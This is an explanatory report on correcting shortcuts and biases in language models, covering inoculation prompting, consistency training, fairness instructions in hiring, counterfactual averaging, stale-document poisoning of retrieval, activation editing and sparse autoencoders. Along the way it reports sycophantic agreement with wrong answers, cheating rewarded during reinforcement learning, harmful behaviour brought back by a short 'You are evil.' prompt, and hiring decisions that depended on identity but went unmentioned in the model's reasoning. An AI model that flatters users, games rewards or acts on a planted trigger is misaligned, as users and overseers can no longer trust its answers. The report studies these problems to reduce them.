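Inoculation prompting takes little extra work, but the developer has to know the unwanted feature in advance, and the wording can matter a great deal. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". The model still learns the unwanted behaviour. When the researchers asked the inoculated review model to use the ambiance link, it relied on the link more than a model trained without inoculation did. In a companion paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues brought back harmful behaviour with a short prompt such as "You are evil."

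Later versions of inoculation prompting are designed to make the unwanted behaviour harder to bring back, whether by accident or on purpose. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz and colleagues add some examples without the unwanted trait and pair them with ordinary prompts. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with a new token that users can't type, and remove the token before release. They tested both methods on a Qwen model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the English instruction, 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful after training with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method, compared with 0.1% after training with the new token.

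However, the new token did little against sycophancy. The Qwen model agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% without inoculation and 17.7% with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6. They also cite research in which the technique gave only partial protection when reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

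### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers when a prompt is reworded or repeated. It is inexpensive because the developer doesn't have to supply correct answers, but it can also strengthen a shortcut. Suppose a model names a famous brand in seven of ten answers to the same request. If the developer trains the model on its highest-confidence answer, it may name the famous brand every time.

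Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the models had learned to agree with users from maths examples in which the user's answer was always right, so agreeing was a shortcut that replaced checking the answer. With methods that train on the model's own selected or revised answers, only 25% of 174 runs reduced this sycophancy. Training on a single answer without selection left it almost unchanged, so the step that selects or revises answers seems to have caused the increase in sycophancy.

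Two other methods use counterfactual pairs. One trains the model to answer a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would answer the same prompt without the cue, and the other trains the model's internal activity to match in the same way. The first increased sycophancy by an average of 10.0 percentage points and the second by 18.8. This training helps only if the answer without the cue is sound, and these models had often already learned to flatter users even without the cue.

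Consistency training can also weaken a shortcut. When Africa and Mani planted the ambiance correlation in restaurant reviews, about half of 173 runs reduced the model's reliance on it. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise, which may be why they survived the selection. Earlier preference training also protected models from becoming more sycophantic. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training but hardly changed in the instruction-trained versions.

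### When one correction creates another correlation

Schwartz and Stanovsky objected that balancing could continue without end. Balancing one feature can also make another informative. Suppose a dataset has 200 product reviews, and customers who like an unknown brand always write a long review to explain why.

| Reviews | Before balancing | Of which long | After balancing | Of which long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
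| Famous brand, positive | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Unknown brand, positive | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Famous brand, negative | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Unknown brand, negative | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |

Before balancing, 20 of the 36 long reviews (56%) were positive, so length was almost useless for predicting whether a review was positive. After balancing, brand had no predictive value, but 20 of the 24 long reviews (83%) were positive. A model trained on the balanced set could learn to rely on length instead of brand.

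Correcting one bias can introduce or strengthen another. Román Jaimes's edited examples removed the link between phrases and labels, but they were all labelled "entailment" or "contradiction". This cut the share of neutral examples from a third to a sixth, so a classifier could gain by choosing "neutral" less often. Mixing in ordinary examples reduced this imbalance. In preference training, Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising length made a model sound more confident. Fazla and Hashemi cite a 2023 paper on images in which mitigating one shortcut amplified others, a problem its title calls the "whac-a-mole dilemma".

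These cases are a reason to test for new shortcuts after each correction, but not to leave a harmful one in place. A method that also reduced reliance on features nobody had named would better answer the objection. Inoculation prompting mostly doesn't do this, since naming the wrong feature helped much less. Fazla and Hashemi's selection method does better, because it improved worst-group accuracy on four image datasets without using information about the spurious feature. However, each dataset was known to contain a strong spurious correlation, and the researchers measured accuracy only on the groups defined by that correlation. The tie pairs for reward models are the closest equivalent for text.

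In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to make networks learn new features without identifying any shortcut. He used images from Shah and colleagues that join a digit to a vehicle. Networks trained on these images normally use only the digit. He trained one network, found the strongest directions in its weights, blocked the next network from using them, and repeated the process. The early networks ignored the vehicle, but later ones had begun to use it, since swapping it for the other kind changed most of their answers.

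In larger image networks, blocking directions no longer helped, because the networks seemed to rebuild the same features in another form. Penalising similarity between the networks' internal activity worked better. Yunis then tried that penalty and several related methods on language modelling, but none led to significantly better predictions of unfamiliar text than training a group of networks separately in the ordinary way.

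## Correcting a model that is already trained

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt, edit the input, combine several answers or supply current documents. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also edit its internal activity or limit what further training can change.

### Instructions to ignore a feature

The simplest correction is to tell the model what to ignore. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real CVs from information technology workers, changed the name and pronouns to suggest the applicant's race and gender, and asked models whether to interview the person. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal, the longest set out principles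 of fair hiring over several paragraphs, and another asked the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions.

With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work. The four open models the researchers tested selected Black and White applicants for interviews at rates less than two percentage points apart. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed preferences of 6 to 9 points when they were limited to yes-or-no answers. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and some combinations of model, prompt and instruction had gaps of up to 15 points.

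All the preferences that emerged favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The culture description, which came from Meta, contained passages about diversity that could have explained this direction, but the preferences were about as large after the researchers deleted those passages.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision removed the measurable preference in the Meta prompt. The preference returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. An employer could not have noticed the preference by reading the reasons. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4's decision depended on the applicant's identity for 63 CVs, and it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

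Users could also ask a model to list its criteria before it sees the options, or to give the case for an alternative to its first choice. Karvonen and Marks tested neither. A model that lists its criteria first can't adjust them to suit a favoured brand, but it may not apply them. In the study of programming languages, for example, models usually wrote in Python even for projects where they ranked other languages higher. The case for an alternative makes the user aware of a second option, but models can produce plausible arguments for opposite decisions, as Claude did about the janitor's loan.

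*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* points out that an instruction to be fair relies on the model's own understanding of bias. More specific instructions are not always enough either. Requests for cheaper drugs changed only some recommendations, and telling a model to prefer updated evidence barely increased how often it fully incorporated a revised guideline.

### Removing the feature from the input

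If a developer deletes the applicant's name or the product's brand before the model reads the text, it can't affect the answer directly, but other details may still reveal it. A detail that stands in for a removed feature is called a proxy.

Suppose 10% of applicants belong to a certain ethnic group, and 60% of that group but only 2% of other applicants mention a particular student society. Among the applicants who mention it, the share from the group is

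(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 77%.

A model that has learned this link can still treat the applicants differently after their names are removed. Similarly, a patented ingredient or a slogan could identify a skincare brand after its name is removed.

Karvonen and Marks tested a proxy for race by removing the names and adding one line about an alumni network. The line linked the applicant either to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or to Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White and of broadly similar standing. The open models favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges despite the fairness instructions. Part of this preference could be due to something other than race, such as the colleges' prestige.

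Removing every proxy would also remove useful information. An employer may have good reason to consider where someone studied, and a buyer with an allergy needs to know the patented ingredient.

### Averaging over edited inputs

Instead of removing a feature, a developer can show the model several versions of the input and combine its answers. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, developed this idea in October 2026. A second model rewrites the input once for each possible value of the spurious feature and leaves everything else alone. The original model answers every version, and the final answer is a weighted average:

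final probability = Σ *w*ₛ · P(answer | version *s*).

The method produces the same set of versions whichever one the user supplied, so the original feature no longer affects the result. The remaining problem is how to choose the weights *w*ₛ.

Suppose a model estimates whether a moisturiser suits a buyer. In its training data, 90% of suitable products and 10% of unsuitable ones had a famous brand. Ignoring the brand, one product's details give a 60% probability that it is suitable, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the brand is famous, the model multiplies those odds by nine, because famous brands were nine times as common among suitable products as among unsuitable ones, and estimates 93%. If the brand is unknown, it divides the odds by nine and estimates 14%. An equally weighted average of the two estimates would be 54%.

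The best weight for each version is the probability that a product with these details had that kind of brand in the training data. For the famous brand, this is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58,

and the combined answer is 0.58 × 93% + 0.42 × 14% = 60%, the probability supported by the details alone.

A user who sees only the model's two answers can't work this out, because different training data could have produced the same answers:

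| | Training set A | Training set B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable products with a famous brand | 90% | 98.8% |
| Unsuitable products with a famous brand | 10% | 50% |
| Model's answer for the famous version | 93% | 93% |
| Model's answer for the unknown version | 14% | 14% |
| Best weight for the famous version | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Correct combined answer | 60% | 87% |

Matton and colleagues therefore estimate the weights from the probability that the model assigns to the text of each version. If products with these details usually had a famous brand in training, the model should find the famous version more probable. This works only if the model's text predictions and its answers reflect the same training data, and if the edited versions read equally naturally. The method checks a batch of inputs, without needing to know the correct answers, in three ways:

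1. It measures how much changing the feature moves the model's answer. If the effect is small, equal weights are already close to the best ones.
2. It checks whether one version gets most of the weight almost every time, which can happen when one kind of edit reads more naturally.
3. It checks whether the weights follow the same correlation as the answers. If a famous brand raises the model's estimate, the famous version should get more weight when the product's details look more suitable.

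The method uses the weights if they pass all three checks and equal weights otherwise. Under the researchers' assumptions, any fixed weights distort the probabilities but still rank the inputs in the right order. A shopping assistant that rates products separately and recommends the highest-rated one needs only the order, so equal weights could be enough.

The researchers tested the method on six open models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models graded maths solutions that ended with the user's opinion, such as a statement that the solution was correct. In the other, they told attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with gender as the spurious feature. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data with a strong link between the feature and the answer, then reversed the link in the test. The scores are the chance that a model ranks a random example of one class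 above a random example of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task and training | Original answers | Weighted answers | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, trained on texts and labels | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, trained on labels only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Maths, no fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.609 | not applicable |
| Biographies, trained on texts and labels | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
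| Biographies, trained on labels only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Biographies, no fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.792 | not applicable |

The method helped least on biographies when the models had not been fine-tuned, probably because those models already relied less on gender. Deleting the feature often ranked the examples almost as well as averaging did. With the fine-tuned models, deletion scored 0.919 and 0.942 on biographies and about 0.66 on maths. On maths, however, the probabilities were much less accurate after deletion than with equal weights.

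Averaging leaves proxies in place, just as deletion does, because the second model changes only what the developer asks it to change. The developer must also know the feature and its possible values, and pay for several answers to each request. Estimating the weights requires text probabilities that many companies don't provide, but the developer can use equal weights without them. A simple version of the method shuffles a list of options several times and averages the results, which reduces a preference for the first item.

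### Current and outdated documents

Retrieval can correct outdated advice by putting newer information in the prompt. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%. But GPT-5.4 scored only 36.1% with one outside search tool and 41.0% with another, both lower than its score without search.

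*Stale-Document Poisoning*, a September 2026 study, measured how often an outdated document makes a model get a question wrong that it had answered correctly by itself. It used 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform rules where the correct answer had changed. On medical questions, one outdated document overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

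With that instruction, the rates for four open models ranged from 17% to 91%, depending on the model and subject. Software answers were the hardest to overturn. Although GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

Current documents, by contrast, corrected 97% to 100% of the models' wrong answers on the medical questions and never made a correct answer wrong. The models followed almost any document that contained instructions, so whether retrieval helped depended mainly on which document they received.

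To test whether dates help, the researchers took 50 documents and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. Each document's advice was still valid on the earlier date but not on the later one. Qwen2.5 72B changed its answer correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen did so in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. A publication date doesn't show when advice expires. A developer could store expiry dates with the documents if someone knows them.

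Ranking newer documents higher in the search results reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Wrong dates could make the outdated documents rank higher.

Hu and colleagues examined where search-assisted models go wrong. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the model had found the necessary information. They then asked the question again with only the right documents, and once more with the other documents added back. GPT-5.4 used the evidence incorrectly in 88.9% of its failures and failed to find it in 27.8%, with some failures involving both. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the evidence incorrectly in 100% of its failures and failed to find it in 23.1%. Conflicting documents caused most of the mistakes in using evidence.

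The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 mini the right documents together with various misleading ones:

| Misleading documents added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated | 64.6% |
| Outdated, or about a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same, plus old articles with new dates and invented facts | 43.1% |
| The same, with the web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated documents did far less harm here than in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, lowering accuracy by six points. The main reason is probably that GPT-5.4 mini also had the current document and could compare the two, whereas the models in that study saw only the outdated one. The questions and models also differed.

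Models can use dates and web addresses as shortcuts. In two earlier tests of this kind, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by picking the newest. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing their content, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web domains of correct and false documents lowered it by 23.6 points. Having GPT-5.4 mini judge each document before answering raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% against redated and invented documents, but slightly lowered it when the misleading documents were genuine.

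### Editing a direction in the model's activity

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept such as an applicant's race often corresponds to a direction. Karvonen and Marks used such directions to reduce the hiring preferences that their instructions to the model had failed to prevent.

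They first ran each model on artificial decision scenarios that differed in the person's race or gender. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result to get a direction *u*. They also calculated *b*, the point halfway between the two groups along that direction. When the model later assessed real CVs, they replaced every activation *v* with

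*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose the two groups average 9 and 11 along the direction. The midpoint is 10, so the edit moves an activation at 8.7 or 11.5 to 10 and leaves all other directions unchanged. The model can no longer distinguish the groups along this direction. Moving every activation to zero would also remove the difference, but zero is far from any value the model normally produces. This may be why, in early tests, setting activations along the direction to zero damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

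The researchers applied the edit at every layer, for both race and gender. In the realistic prompts, it usually reduced the bias to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced the preference for applicants from historically Black colleges, although the researchers had found the direction without any information about colleges. This suggests that race was at least part of the reason for that preference, and that an internal edit can reduce the effect of some proxies that nobody has listed.

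The table shows the effect on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, MMLU, and on the share of all applicants the models would interview.

| Model | General knowledge | Interview rate, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

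Correcting bias can't fully explain why Gemma 3 12B's interview rate rose by 13.5 points, though Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to bias correction. If an edit closes a 12-point gap by moving two equally sized groups to a level between their original rates, the overall rate can change by at most six points. The edit must therefore also have made the model more lenient in general. With the short prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

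The method may not work as well in other settings. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier research in which removing information about race from two smaller models cut bias by about half but did not carry over well to prompts with a different format. Their own study covered only two races and two genders, and the models it tested are now old. An edit applied to every request could also cause errors when the attribute matters, such as when a doctor asks about the risk of sickle cell disease.

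### Removing features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation into a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · Σ |*f*ⱼ|,

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the version rebuilt from the features, and *f*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j*. The first term keeps the rebuilt activation accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers can look for a feature that responds to something unwanted, set it to zero and let the model continue with the rebuilt activation.

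Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this in *SteerRM* to make reward models less sensitive to formatting. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one in plain text and one with formatting such as headings and lists. They then set to zero the ten features that rose most strongly and consistently with formatting. Without retraining, this raised the accuracy of six reward models by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hard cases in a test, where style is most likely to mislead.

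Most of the formatting features were in the first few layers. After the tenth layer, the autoencoders could not reconstruct the activations accurately, probably because they were trained on the original language model and not on the reward models. A preference that depends on the meaning of an answer, such as one for confident claims, might form in those later layers and be harder to remove.

To check whether an autoencoder separates two concepts, researchers often train a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender go together. They then set the gender features to zero and test the classifier on balanced data, a procedure described in *Aligned Training* (2026). *AdaptiveK* (2025) gives the score as

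(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an ideal classifier − accuracy before).

If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and a classifier trained directly on the right concept reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

A high score on a simple dataset is weak evidence that SHIFT will work on harder problems. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios* reports that researchers could remove the gender shortcut from a standard set of biographies without a sparse autoencoder. The post attributes this to the simplicity of the dataset and doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

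*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises the related problem that an autoencoder may represent a simple cue that usually accompanies a complex behaviour, rather than the behaviour itself. The behaviour may involve many small changes in the activations, and representing these can incur a much larger penalty on feature strength than representing the cue. This resembles simplicity bias. A feature that seems to track careful reasoning might respond only to words such as "therefore", and a developer who removed it could leave the behaviour intact.

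### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Developers can try to stop a model from learning a new shortcut during fine-tuning. In concept-ablation fine-tuning, they remove the direction for an unwanted concept from the activations while they train, so the model can't reduce its error by relying on that direction. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* notes that this method requires labelled examples of the concept and can hurt performance if the model was already using the same direction for the intended task.

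The paper proposes an alternative called GRASP, which doesn't require labels. The developer fine-tunes the model once normally and finds the strongest direction in the resulting change to each set of weights. They then discard the result and fine-tune the original model again, this time subtracting the part of every update that follows the direction found for those weights. The model keeps what it had already learned along that direction but can't add to it.

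The method assumes that the unwanted trait is the same in every example while the task varies. In the earlier example of skincare advice that always mentions one little-known brand, the brand mention shifts the weights in the same direction each time, while the advice about acne, sunscreen and dry skin shifts them in different directions. The strongest shared direction therefore probably corresponds to the brand.

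In one experiment, GRASP removed all the misaligned answers that a model gave to general questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, and kept 98% of the performance on the fine-tuning task. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. GRASP more than halved the resulting shift in the model's answers on unrelated political topics and improved its financial advice. But because GRASP looks for surprising traits, it may miss a preference for a famous brand.

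### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Features covered | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The prompt | Those the user names | Success in a simple test may not carry over to realistic prompts |
| Removal from the input | The input | Those removed, but not their proxies | Can delete useful information |
| Averaging over edits | The input and several answers; text probabilities for estimated weights | Those with known alternative values | Higher cost; an edit may change other details |
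| Retrieval | A search tool or document collection | Missing and outdated facts | Outdated or false documents can overturn correct answers |
| Editing a direction | The weights | Those with labelled examples, and some proxies | Can lower other abilities and change how often the model says yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | The weights and a suitable autoencoder | Those the autoencoder represents separately | Inaccurate rebuilt activations; may remove only a cue |
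| Concept ablation | The weights and fine-tuning data | Labelled concepts in the new data | Can remove information the task needs |
| GRASP | The weights and fine-tuning data | Surprising traits shared by the examples | Takes two rounds of fine-tuning; can block a small part of the task |

Methods that work from outside the model correct different errors. Retrieval can supply a new drug guideline but may not stop a model from preferring a famous brand, since the retrieved documents may favour the same brand. Removal and averaging can reduce the brand's influence, but neither can supply a price that the model never learned. None of these studies measured product recommendations. A shopper could still combine the two approaches by pasting in current specifications and prices, replacing the brand names with letters, and checking whether the recommendation changes.
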